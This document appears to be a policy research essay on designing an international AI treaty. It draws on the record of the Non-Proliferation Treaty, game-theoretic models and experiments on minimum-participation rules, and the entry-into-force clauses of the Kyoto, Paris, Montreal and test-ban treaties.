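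The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. Israel claimed self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without the council's approval. Powerful states can act without a legal basis, but it will be harder to attract members to a treaty that depends on them doing so.

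The lawful route is a Security Council resolution. A club of the United States and China would need nine votes in all and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. It might pass a resolution against a small country, but not against any of those three, since each could veto it. Those three also have nuclear weapons, as do India and Israel, so the threat of force is weakest against several of the outsiders most able to build advanced AI.

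A member might also misuse the article by attacking a rival's data centre on weak evidence. The Executive Council reviews each attack, but in the two-country version the United States or China could block a finding against itself. In the 15-seat version, a majority could rule against either country.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record

NPT members have used nearly all of these tools. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The United States pressed South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1980s to abandon secret weapons programmes. Both depended on American protection that they could not get elsewhere, so the United States could threaten to withhold it. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

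India, Pakistan and Israel depended less on any one country, or had friends that tolerated their weapons programmes. Israel had probably built its first weapons before the treaty took effect in 1970. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, but resumed it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. American officials knew roughly what Pakistan was doing but lacked the will to stop it. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998.

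A club can also give up on excluding a country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group gradually made it harder for India to buy reactors and fuel. But in 2008, at America's urging, it exempted India from its rules, although India had not joined the NPT or given up its nuclear weapons. An AI holdout could reasonably expect to outlast an embargo if it became a useful enough ally.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. MIRI's draft treaty would require a departing country to give a year's notice and to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. The researchers admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build. A government that has decided to race has a strong reason to keep its chips, and if it did, the draft would rely on what it calls Protective Actions.

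Since the treaty took effect, four countries have built their first nuclear weapons: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That is about one every 14 years. If countries outside an AI treaty built superintelligence at the same rate λ, the chance of at least one doing so within t years would be

1 − e^(−λt).

Over ten years, the chance is about 51%. If each such failure had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, the risk over ten years would be about 7%. This rate is estimated from only four cases, and an AI project might take much less time than a bomb programme, or be much harder for a small country to finish. Still, the estimate somewhat supports the view of MIRI's researchers that an AI treaty would have to do better than the NPT.

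### Are chips easier to choke off than uranium?

Supporters of a club can reply that the NPT's task was harder. Uranium ore is found in many countries, and a government can enrich it in a fairly small plant that it may be able to hide. The IAEA assumes that eight kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, and plutonium lasts for thousands of years. Chipmaking is far more concentrated, and chips go out of date quickly, so a country that wants to stay near the frontier must keep buying them.

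Large data centres are also hard to hide. MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could easily find one with 100,000 H100-equivalents and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

The reply is strongest at the start of a treaty and weakens each year. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall much over time, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability does. If it keeps falling threefold a year, a month-long project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need only about 1,200 in four years, close to the number the researchers doubt anyone would notice. Members cannot enforce the draft's research ban in a country that hasn't joined.

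An embargo would also not remove the chips already outside the United States and China. If China belongs to the club, it would have to deny outsiders the chips it makes. If China is not a member, it could eventually sell those chips to any country the club had cut off.

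## How minimum-participation rules work in theory and in experiments

Tariffs and embargoes penalize states that stay outside a treaty. A minimum-participation clause gives them a different reason to join. If too few states ratify, the treaty never takes effect, so outsiders cannot benefit from other states' restraint. A government that hoped to leave the effort to others must consider whether they would still make that effort without its signature.

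Economists have worked out when this reason is strong, mostly for pollution, and have tested some of their answers in experiments where people play games for money.

### Treaties that nobody can enforce

No court or police force can make a government keep its promises under a treaty. Barrett (1994) asked which environmental treaties could survive without outside enforcement. Economists call a treaty self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Barrett concluded that when many countries share a problem, a self-enforcing treaty achieves little more than the countries would achieve separately.

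Later work has often reached similar results. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review the literature in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* and report that in the founding papers, typically only two or three countries would join without an extra incentive. Under one common way of modelling costs and damage, at most four countries join, however many there are.

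Suppose ten identical states each decide whether to restrain themselves. A state that does so loses 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state restrains itself alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all ten restrained themselves, each would get 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, for a total of 65.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models a treaty whose members decide together whether restraint is worthwhile for them, while outsiders carry on as before. If each member loses 3.5 by restraining itself and gains 1 for every member that does so, three members would each end up with 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so they would not restrain themselves. Four members would each gain 0.5. The smallest worthwhile treaty therefore has four members, the first whole number above 3.5/1.

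That treaty is also stable. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves, and the leaver's gain falls from 0.5 to zero. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it already gains 4 without restraining itself and would gain only 1.5 as a member. The four members and six outsiders together gain 26, well short of the 65 they would gain if all ten joined.

Changing the cost of restraint changes the size of the treaty, in a discouraging way.

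| Cost of restraint to each state | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain from that treaty | Total gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All ten states join only in the last row, where they gain almost nothing by cooperating. When restraint requires little sacrifice, two states have good reason to act without the others, and the other eight can safely leave it to them. Barrett showed that, in his model generally, a treaty can keep nearly every country in the world as a member only when the total gains from cooperating are small.

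States deal with one another year after year, so they might threaten to end cooperation permanently if any state defected. In theory, that threat can sustain cooperation among any number of patient states. But after a defection, the remaining states would all be better off dropping the threat and resuming cooperation, and a state tempted to defect can foresee this. Barrett therefore counted only threats that the other states would still want to carry out after a defection. By that test, with a cost of 3.5 and a benefit of 1, full cooperation is possible in a world of four states but not five.

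### Adding a threshold to the ten-state example

Now suppose that the treaty takes effect only when seven states have ratified, and that every state believes this threshold will hold. Once six have ratified, the next state is pivotal. It gets 7 − 3.5 = 3.5 if it ratifies and nothing if it refuses, so it ratifies. An eighth state would get 4.5 by joining but gets 7 without joining, so it stays out. If the threshold is ten, every state is pivotal.

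| Ratifications required | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (four join) | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| Seven | 3.5 | 7 | 45.5 |
| Ten | 6.5 | no outsiders | 65 |

A threshold of ten works only if the other nine states refuse to go ahead without the tenth, and they may not keep to that refusal. If nine have ratified and the tenth won't, international law lets the nine bring the treaty into force among themselves, either through a new agreement or by applying the old one provisionally, and they would gain 5.5 each. If the tenth state expects them to do so, it stays out and gets 9 instead of the 6.5 it would get as a member. The ninth state can then reason the same way about the other eight, and so on until four members remain. None of those four would leave, because the remaining three would rather have no treaty. The result is the same as without a threshold.

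How well the clause works therefore depends on whether states would give up a treaty worth having. Theorists disagree about this. According to Grabisch and colleagues, models that predict small treaties assume that the remaining members carry on after a departure, while models that predict worldwide ones assume that any departure destroys the agreement. A clause requiring every state to ratify writes the second assumption into the treaty, but governments can still amend the treaty.

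Barrett noticed that most real treaties end up with more members than their thresholds require. Deterring free riding does not easily explain this, since the countries that joined after the threshold was met could have stayed out. He suggested that in most treaties the minimum-participation clause instead helps states coordinate.

### When only full membership helps

Coordination matters most in weakest-link problems. Suppose restraint still costs each state 3.5, but each gains 10 if all ten restrain themselves and nothing if even one does not. Full membership is still worth 6.5 to each state.

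Free riding disappears, because a state that dropped out would save 3.5 and lose 10. But if any state stays out, the others pay 3.5 each for nothing, so either all ten join or none does. Without a minimum-participation threshold, a state should join only if it thinks there is at least a 35% chance that all nine others will. That takes a lot of trust, because if the nine decide independently, each must be about 89% likely to join.

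With a threshold of ten, no state has to contribute anything until all ten have ratified, so a state can ratify early without risk. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, point out that such games can still end with nobody joining, since a state that is sure the others will refuse gains nothing by ratifying. But it also loses nothing, so one hopeful government could start the process.

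The threshold gives a state no reason to join if joining would leave it worse off. Suppose that the tenth state gains only 2 from full restraint. It would lose 1.5 by joining, so it refuses, and the other nine forgo a combined gain of 58.5. They could pay it 1.5 to join, but it knows roughly how much they would gain and can ask for much more. In a weakest-link problem, such a state can ruin the treaty with or without a minimum-participation clause. In the earlier example, where benefits add up, the clause gives the tenth state its veto, because nine states that could have gained 5.5 each without it would get nothing.

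AI risk probably lies between the two cases. Suppose that each state's restraint gives everyone 0.5, and that everyone gains a further 5 if all ten do so. Full membership is again worth 6.5 to each state. If the treaty takes effect with eight members, they get 0.5 each and the two outsiders get 4 each. Neither outsider would join alone, since its gain would fall from 4 to 1, but if both joined, each would get 6.5. A low threshold can therefore leave a treaty a few members short of its largest benefit, unless the remaining states agree to join together.

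### Who wants which threshold

Countries choose the threshold themselves, and they don't all want the same one. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models a process in which countries first agree on a threshold, then decide whether to sign, and then set their policies. In the model, all the countries accept a threshold that sustains the treaty, but only some of them join.

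A country that plans to stay out of a treaty still has a reason to agree to a participation threshold, because it gains more when more states join. In the ten-state example, an outsider gets 4 if four states join and 7 if seven do. Its favourite threshold is therefore nine, the highest that doesn't require it to join. It would get 9 if it were the one state left out.

Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, found a similar result when countries differ. Requiring everyone to join would be efficient, but a country with bargaining power may obtain a threshold that lets at least one country free-ride. In the ten-state example, if one state convinced the others that it would never sign, they would each get 5.5 by accepting a threshold of nine and nothing by insisting on ten.

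Real negotiators seem to think along these lines. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (Kesternich, 2016) reports a survey of delegates to the climate talks. Those from small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour high membership thresholds, while those from industrialised countries favoured a small club of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition preferred an emissions threshold low enough for the treaty to take effect without them. An AI treaty might divide governments in a similar way. A country whose AI industry is promising but not yet at the frontier might argue that the treaty should not require its signature.

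When countries differ, one threshold may not be enough. Harstad's *Flexible Integration* compares requiring every country to take part with letting each one choose. Choice works better when countries differ a lot and affect one another little. The best rule of the kind he considers combines a minimum, below which nobody goes ahead, with a second threshold, above which everybody must take part. He was writing about the European Union, whose members have already accepted some decisions they voted against. A worldwide treaty cannot use the second threshold because it cannot bind a state without its consent. Catastrophic AI would affect every country severely, so Harstad's reasoning counts against leaving participation to choice, but treaty law guarantees states that choice.

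### What people do when they play the game

In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011), 72 people played a game in groups of six for 20 rounds. In each round, a player could keep 10 units of money or contribute them, and each contribution gave every group member about 4.5 units. The players first voted on how many of them had to join before an agreement took effect. They could watch each other's votes change for a minute, and the most popular number won. Each player then decided whether to join, seeing how many others had joined or refused. If enough people joined, the members had to contribute. If not, everyone kept their money.

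In half the groups, every contribution counted, so the group earned most if all six players joined. These groups set the threshold at six in 86 of 120 rounds, and everybody joined in 82 of those. On average, they earned 87.5% of the maximum possible. Earlier experiments with similar incentives but no vote on a threshold had reached 22% to 60%.

In the other groups only the first three contributions produced any benefit, so the best outcome was for three people to contribute and three to free ride. Each member of a three-person agreement ended the round with 13.5 and each free rider with 23.5, while everyone ended with 10 if there was no agreement. The players chose a threshold of three in 59 of 120 rounds but met it in only 28 of them. In nearly all of the 31 failures, a player whose signature was needed deliberately refused, giving up 3.5. In 18 of the failures, that player had voted for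 a threshold of three.

McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality. A player who dislikes inequality votes for a threshold of three, hoping to free ride. If three others refuse to join first, the player would rather have no agreement than pay while they don't. Groups also set the threshold at six in 31 rounds, even though the extra contributions were worth nothing. Members earned 13.5 each whether three people joined or six, so the only effect of the higher threshold was to reduce the earnings of each would-be free rider by 10.

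The same six people played together for 20 rounds, so a refusal may also have been a way to tell the others that it was their turn to pay. That probably doesn't fully explain the refusals, because the same economists later saw similar ones when they changed the groups between rounds. The 2011 figures come from only 12 groups, three for each version of the game.

McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, tested the explanation more directly by changing how much better off free riders were. With the threshold held fixed, people formed profitable agreements less often as the free riders' advantage grew. McEvoy and Stranlund had also expected a higher threshold to help, because it leaves fewer free riders to resent, but it didn't. They suspect that it is harder to get more people to act together. In experiments from the 1980s, groups of seven also succeeded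 less often when five people had to contribute instead of three.

A threshold that leaves room for free riders also rewards the first states to refuse. With ten states and a threshold of seven, the first three to rule out joining get 7 each, and the rest must choose between 3.5 and nothing. In *Not it*, McEvoy (2010) tested this with people who could opt out in real time and found that they were more likely to rush to opt out when free riding paid more. Governments could also opt out early by having their parliaments vote against joining.

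Gerber and colleagues tested participation rules in groups of four. Joining meant giving up all of one's money, and each unit given paid 0.4 units to everyone in the group. If all four joined, each finished with 1.6 times their starting money. If three joined, each of them finished with 1.2 times and the free rider with 2.2 times. One version required all four to join, and another required three. In a third, the group first needed all four and, if that failed, got a second chance with three.

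The looser rule produced slightly fewer agreements, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Groups earned the most in the two versions that first asked for full participation. Many groups accepted one free rider, which Gerber and colleagues take as a sign that strong dislike of inequality is not very common. Their result and McEvoy's can both be right if people tolerate one free rider in four more easily than three in six.

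Gerber and colleagues note that their players were identical, the groups were small and enforcement was perfect. Still, the experiments give some support to asking every country that matters to join before settling for fewer, though less to a threshold of 190 countries, since the groups had only four to seven people.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Negotiators who can choose a ratification threshold may still not know how much restraint would prevent a disaster. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes in detail an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg that shows how much this uncertainty can matter.

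Ten players could each contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 and up to ten that cost €1. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each player. If the group's total fell below a danger threshold, each player lost €15. The threshold was exactly 150 chips in one version. In the others, it was equally likely to be any number in a range centred on 150. Ten groups played each version.

Inside a range R chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by about 1/R, so it is worth roughly 15/R + 0.05 euros to the player who buys it. Players have to buy some of the €1 chips to get anywhere near 150.

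| Danger threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15, if it is the last chip needed | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | about €1.50 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | about €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | about €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | about €0.20 | 0% |

Cooperation collapsed completely once an extra chip was worth less than the euro it cost. Players in the bottom rows faced the same loss as everyone else, but none could tell whether their own contribution would prevent it, so each had a reason to leave contributing to others.

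Better information about the threshold can help if it is very precise. In the same paper's experiment, some groups of six learned halfway through that the threshold, which could have been anything from $0 to $240, was between $108 and $132. They cooperated more after this warning, but did not reliably avoid the loss. A warning that narrowed the range only to between $84 and $156 did not help.

Scientists are nowhere near this precise about AI. Nobody can say to within a factor of ten how much computing power it would take to train a system that could cause a catastrophe. A ratification threshold helps here because a pivotal state knows the treaty will fail unless it joins, even if nobody knows where the danger begins. But that state will care only if it believes the treaty would make it safer. The experiments described here test a vote on membership and an uncertain danger separately, so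 they don't show what happens when groups face both.

### How an AI treaty differs from the models

**States differ in how much their restraint matters.** When all states are alike, counting ratifications is enough. Suppose instead that restraint by each of two frontier states is worth 4 to everyone, and restraint by each of eight others is worth 0.25. All ten together still provide 10. But seven of the eight smaller contributors could meet a threshold of seven while providing only 1.75, leaving more than four-fifths of the danger in place. An AI treaty would therefore have to name particular states or weight them by their share of the dangerous activity, which would give a veto to any state without which the threshold cannot be met.

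Differences between states also make it harder to build a large treaty that achieves much. Grabisch and colleagues cite a model in which large treaties are stable only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good. Li, Fujita and Zhang (2024), who study a minimum-participation rule with payments between countries, find that differences in the cost of restraint have little effect on how many countries join. For AI, differences in how much danger each country creates are likely to matter more than differences in cost.

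**States do not know the payoffs.** In the ten-state example, everyone knows that restraint costs 3.5, but no government knows what limits on AI would cost it or how much danger they would remove. A reluctant government can also exaggerate its costs to get a better deal. The models may also understate what such a government gets without a treaty. A state in the example gets nothing if the treaty fails, but a government that expects to win a race to superintelligence might value that chance at more than the 6.5 it would get from full membership. It would then prefer the treaty to fail, and if the threshold required its signature, it could block the treaty by refusing to sign.

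Barrett argued that a treaty that can deter states from staying out needs nothing more to deter cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do is what it would do if it left. This assumes that the other members notice the cheating, which is hard to see. Suppose a member of the ten-state treaty cheats in secret, and the others end the treaty if they catch it. An honest member gets 6.5, while a cheat gets 9 if undetected and nothing if caught, so cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is at least 28%. In the stable treaty of four, an honest member gets only 0.5 and an undetected cheat gets 3, so the chance would have to be at least 83%. A member of the larger treaty has more to lose, which counts somewhat in favour of wide membership, though inspectors would have more countries to watch.

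**The threat to abandon the treaty if a state stays out has to be believable.** In the first section's example of five states, binding the two leaders cut the risk of catastrophe from 9.7% to about 2%. If the treaty required all five to ratify and a state carrying a 0.5% risk refused, the leaders would have to give up almost the whole reduction to carry out the threat. Hardly anyone, least of all the state that refused, would expect them to do so.

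It is much easier to believe that one leader would refuse to join without the other. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched rivals can each be willing to pause if the other does and race if it doesn't. A clause bringing the treaty into force only once both ratify would match what they would do anyway, but it would let either ratify first without having to pause alone.

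## What entry thresholds did in environmental and arms-control treaties

Governments have used four kinds of entry rule in treaties. A plain count requires a set number of ratifications from any states. Two others add a condition to the count, either that the ratifying states make up a stated share of the problem or that they include certain named states. The strictest rule, a full list, requires every named state to ratify.

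| Treaty | Entry rule | Text adopted | In force | Wait | Share of the problem inside on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 states | September 1992 | April 1997 | 4.7 years | About two-fifths of the chemical weapons that states later declared |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 50 states | July 2017 | January 2021 | 3.5 years | No nuclear weapons |
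| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two-thirds of 1986 consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 | 1.3 years | About 82% of consumption |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide | December 1997 | February 2005 | 7.2 years | About 62% of those emissions |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of the world's greenhouse gases | December 2015 | November 2016 | 0.9 years | About two-thirds of emissions |
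| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three named states and 40 others | June 1968 | March 1970 | 1.7 years | Nearly all warheads, but few of the countries thought likely to build them next |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force | 30 years so far | None |

The last column measures membership rather than coverage. The waiting times depend on many things besides the entry threshold, including how much each treaty required of its members.

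### Plain counts

If a treaty needs only a set number of ratifications to enter into force, no single state can block it, because another state can take its place. Under Article XXI, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making and keeping chemical weapons, would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature in January 1993. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996. Neither the United States nor Russia had ratified by then, although together they owned more than 90% of the chemical weapons that states have since declared.

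Hungary's ratification meant the Chemical Weapons Convention would take effect on 29 April 1997, which gave the American Senate a deadline. The Clinton administration had pulled the convention from a Senate vote in September 1996 because it expected to lose. If the United States had not joined by the deadline, it would have had no seat on the first executive council and no inspectors on the staff, and members would in time have stopped trading certain chemicals with American companies. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April, by 74 votes to 26, and the United States ratified it the next day. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, ratified it in November.

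The Chemical Weapons Convention's entry threshold, a count of ratifications, worked out well but was risky. If the US Senate had refused to ratify, Russia might have stayed out too, and the convention would have bound states with almost no chemical weapons to destroy. The risk was smaller than it looks, because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, and the American chemical industry supported the convention.

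A threshold that only counts ratifications can bring a treaty into force without the states whose weapons it is meant to ban, as happened with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. Under Article 15, the treaty took effect 90 days after the 50th ratification, which came in October 2020. At that point it covered none of the world's roughly 13,000 nuclear warheads. It has kept gaining members, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 101 states that have signed or joined. Its supporters mainly hope to make nuclear weapons disreputable, and a low threshold suits that aim because willing states can start without waiting for the others.

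### A count plus a share of the problem

A share condition stops countries that contribute little from starting a treaty by themselves. It also creates vetoes, and simple arithmetic shows who holds them. Let s be the share the treaty requires and w the share belonging to states that have already refused. Any state whose own share is larger than

1 − s − w

can then block the treaty alone. As more states refuse, w grows and smaller states gain a veto.

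The Montreal Protocol could enter into force only once it was ratified by states that accounted for at least two-thirds of 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A state would have needed more than a third of consumption to block it alone, and none had that much. The United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, each used somewhat less than a third, so if either had stayed out, nearly everyone else would have had to join. Neither wanted its chemical companies bound while the other's were free, and the threshold gave each some assurance that the other would join. American negotiators had first asked for 90%, which might have let Japan or the Soviet Union block the protocol alone.

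Article 16 of the Montreal Protocol set a target date of 1 January 1989 for entry into force, provided that enough states had ratified by then. The European Community ratified in mid-December 1988, which almost certainly took the total past the required two-thirds of 1986 global consumption of the controlled substances, and the protocol entered into force on time. The trade measures against non-parties gave governments another reason to ratify on time.

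The Paris Agreement could take effect only after countries producing at least 55% of global emissions had joined, so a country needed more than 45% to block it alone. China had about 20% and the United States about 18%. Even if the United States had refused to join, China would have needed more than about 27% to block the agreement.

China and the United States joined the Paris Agreement together in September 2016. The EU then ratified it without waiting for all its members to do so, and on 5 October the agreement passed its threshold of 55% of global emissions. It entered into force on 4 November, four days before Americans elected Donald Trump, who had promised to pull out. Governments had hurried partly because no party could leave until four years after the agreement entered into force.

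### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

Kyoto's condition looks almost the same as that of Paris, but its emissions threshold covered only industrialised countries, so each big emitter had a much larger share of the total. The United States had 36.1%. When President George W. Bush abandoned the protocol in 2001, the share needed to block it from entering into force fell from 45% to 8.9%. Russia, with 17.4%, could now block it alone, as could the EU if its members acted together. Japan, with 8.5%, fell just short.

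Russia had little to lose by ratifying. Its target was only to stay at its 1990 emissions level, and its emissions had fallen by about a third since then, mostly because Soviet industry had collapsed. It therefore expected to have a large surplus of emission permits to sell. American companies would have been the biggest buyers, so the American withdrawal reduced the value of that surplus, but it also made Russia's ratification more important for bringing the treaty into force.

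Russia won its first concession at Marrakesh in November 2001, where governments agreed the detailed rules that, according to the United Nations, led countries to ratify. Negotiators nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim each year for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon. This was not worth much, given the size of Russia's surplus of emission allowances.

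The requirement for 55 parties was easy to meet. According to United Nations treaty records, Iceland became the 55th party on 23 May 2002. Only two of the 54 earlier parties, the Czech Republic and Romania, were industrialised countries under the protocol's definition. Together with Iceland, they produced about 2.4% of that group's emissions. The EU ratified eight days later and Japan on 4 June. Poland and Canada ratified in December 2002, which brought the total to about 44%. After that, the emissions threshold could be met only if Russia or the United States ratified.

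Russia waited nearly two more years. Its prime minister had told a summit in Johannesburg in September 2002 that ratification would come soon, but a year later President Putin declined to give a date. In December 2003 his economic adviser said Russia would not ratify the protocol as it stood. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and Putin said that the EU had met Russia halfway and that this was bound to help Kyoto. Russia's parliament approved the protocol that October, and Russia's ambassador handed over the ratification in Nairobi on 18 November, as UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* reported. The protocol took effect 90 days later.

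Nobody can be sure how much of Russia's delay in ratifying the Kyoto Protocol was bargaining, because Putin's government was also divided about whether cutting emissions would hurt the economy. Russia gained only modestly from the trade deal, which was one step towards joining the WTO in 2012. But for two years Russia held up a treaty that the EU, Japan and Canada had all ratified, and it lost almost nothing by doing so.

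The EU could not credibly threaten to drop the whole project if Russia refused to ratify. It had promised to cut its emissions anyway, and its carbon market opened in January 2005, six weeks before the protocol entered into force. Russia could therefore expect much of the European effort to go ahead whatever it did, so it was mostly offering to bring the treaty into legal force.

The Kyoto Protocol covered less than its entry rule suggests. Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 2005* lists 128 parties, but only thirty industrialised countries with binding targets. Those countries probably produced under a third of the world's carbon dioxide that year, and Russia, which produced a large part of that, could meet its target without cuts. The threshold ensured that the protocol covered most industrialised countries' emissions, but it didn't count China's emissions or the strictness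 of each target.

### Naming the leaders

Under Article IX, the Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect only after ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which were to keep the official copies, and by 40 other states. Any one of those three countries could therefore block the treaty by not ratifying it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could not enter into force until the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all ratified it, so each could have blocked it. None did, since American and Soviet diplomats had written much of the text together and both governments wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb. Britain ratified in 1968. The two superpowers completed their ratification procedures on the same day in November 1969. They brought the treaty into force by depositing the documents together on 5 March 1970, so neither had to be bound while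 it waited for the other.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with the countries that owned more than 99% of the world's nuclear warheads. Article IX also required 40 other states to ratify but did not specify which, so it did nothing to bring in the countries that worried people most. The treaty was meant to stop more countries from building nuclear weapons, and few of the countries likely to do so had joined when it began. West Germany ratified only in 1975 and Japan in 1976. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, joined in 1992.

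The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect once the leading nuclear powers it named and a set number of other countries had ratified it. This rule let the treaty start in less than two years and gave the remaining countries time to decide. It suited a danger that most of them would need a decade or more to create. If the next countries had needed only two years to build a bomb, several might have finished before they joined.

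### Forty-four vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. Disagreement over its entry rule nearly caused the treaty to fail. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a detailed account written soon after the talks, reports that most diplomats had expected the rule to be easy to settle once they had agreed everything else.

Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty take effect only after ratification by all eight countries then thought able to test nuclear weapons: the five declared nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Other governments wanted it to take effect after a set number of ratifications, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Listing only the eight would have offended India and Israel, so negotiators proposed longer lists that included all eight.

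Britain first suggested that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty should take effect once the eight nuclear-capable states had ratified it, but India, China and Israel objected to being singled out. Britain then proposed requiring ratification by 37 countries that were due to host important parts of the treaty's monitoring network. India called this coercion and withdrew its monitoring stations.

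Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, proposed a compromise in June 1996. The treaty would wait five years for every state on the list to ratify. If some still had not, it would take effect automatically for the states that had, provided there were at least 75. Any one of those states could instead request a special conference to decide the matter, and any state unwilling to go ahead without the holdouts could postpone its own membership. Russia and Britain rejected the proposal outright.

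With the deadline close, Ramaker gave the hard-liners what they wanted. Under Article XIV of the final text, published in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 countries listed in Annex 2 have ratified. These countries took part in the 1996 talks and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with nuclear reactors. Because the list was based partly on reactors, India could not get off it by leaving a monitoring network.

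This rule included many countries that nobody feared. Bangladesh had no ambition to build nuclear weapons, but it complained that, as one of the poorest nations, it would have to decide on "budgetary arithmetic". It did ratify, but requiring all 44 listed countries to do so lets even a country like Bangladesh delay the treaty for everyone else. If each listed country had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 doing so would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%.

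India blocked the text in Geneva, where the talks ran by consensus, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three. The majority could not, however, override India's veto over the treaty's entry into force.

According to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT"), by November 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it, including 35 of the 44 that must ratify before it can enter into force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the other nine. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Of the five governments that insisted on this strict rule, only Britain has ratified and not revoked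 its ratification.

Russia's ratification in 2000 was the 29th of the 44 required, according to CTBTO's *Russian Federation ratifies Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and the total has risen by only six in the 26 years since. Some of the remaining countries are also waiting for one another. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, many diplomats expect China to ratify only after the United States does, and Pakistan has long tied its position to India's.

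Article XIV lets the ratifying states hold conferences on how to bring the treaty into force sooner. These conferences cannot waive the entry requirement, and delegates in 1996 were already calling the proposal a "handwringing conference". Bjertén (2025), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, reports on the fourteenth, held in New York in September 2025. Governments there welcomed new ratifications, but none of these had brought the treaty closer to taking effect.

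### A test ban without legal force

The treaty has achieved much even though it has never entered into force. The treaty requires a working inspection system from the day it enters into force, so in November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to get the system ready. The commission has run the system ever since.

The CTBTO's monitoring network uses seismic, underwater and low-frequency sound sensors to detect explosions, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. The full plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. In early 1997, only about 2% of the planned low-frequency sound network existed. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations and 14 certified laboratories at the end of 2025. The stations operate under agreements with their host countries, some of which, including China, have not ratified the treaty. China's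 newest certified station dates from 2025. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

Nuclear testing has almost stopped. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban treaty's commission, told the UN in 2026 that there had been more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times. The average from 1945 to 1996 was about 40 a year. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed countries that never signed, carried out all the known tests since the treaty's adoption.

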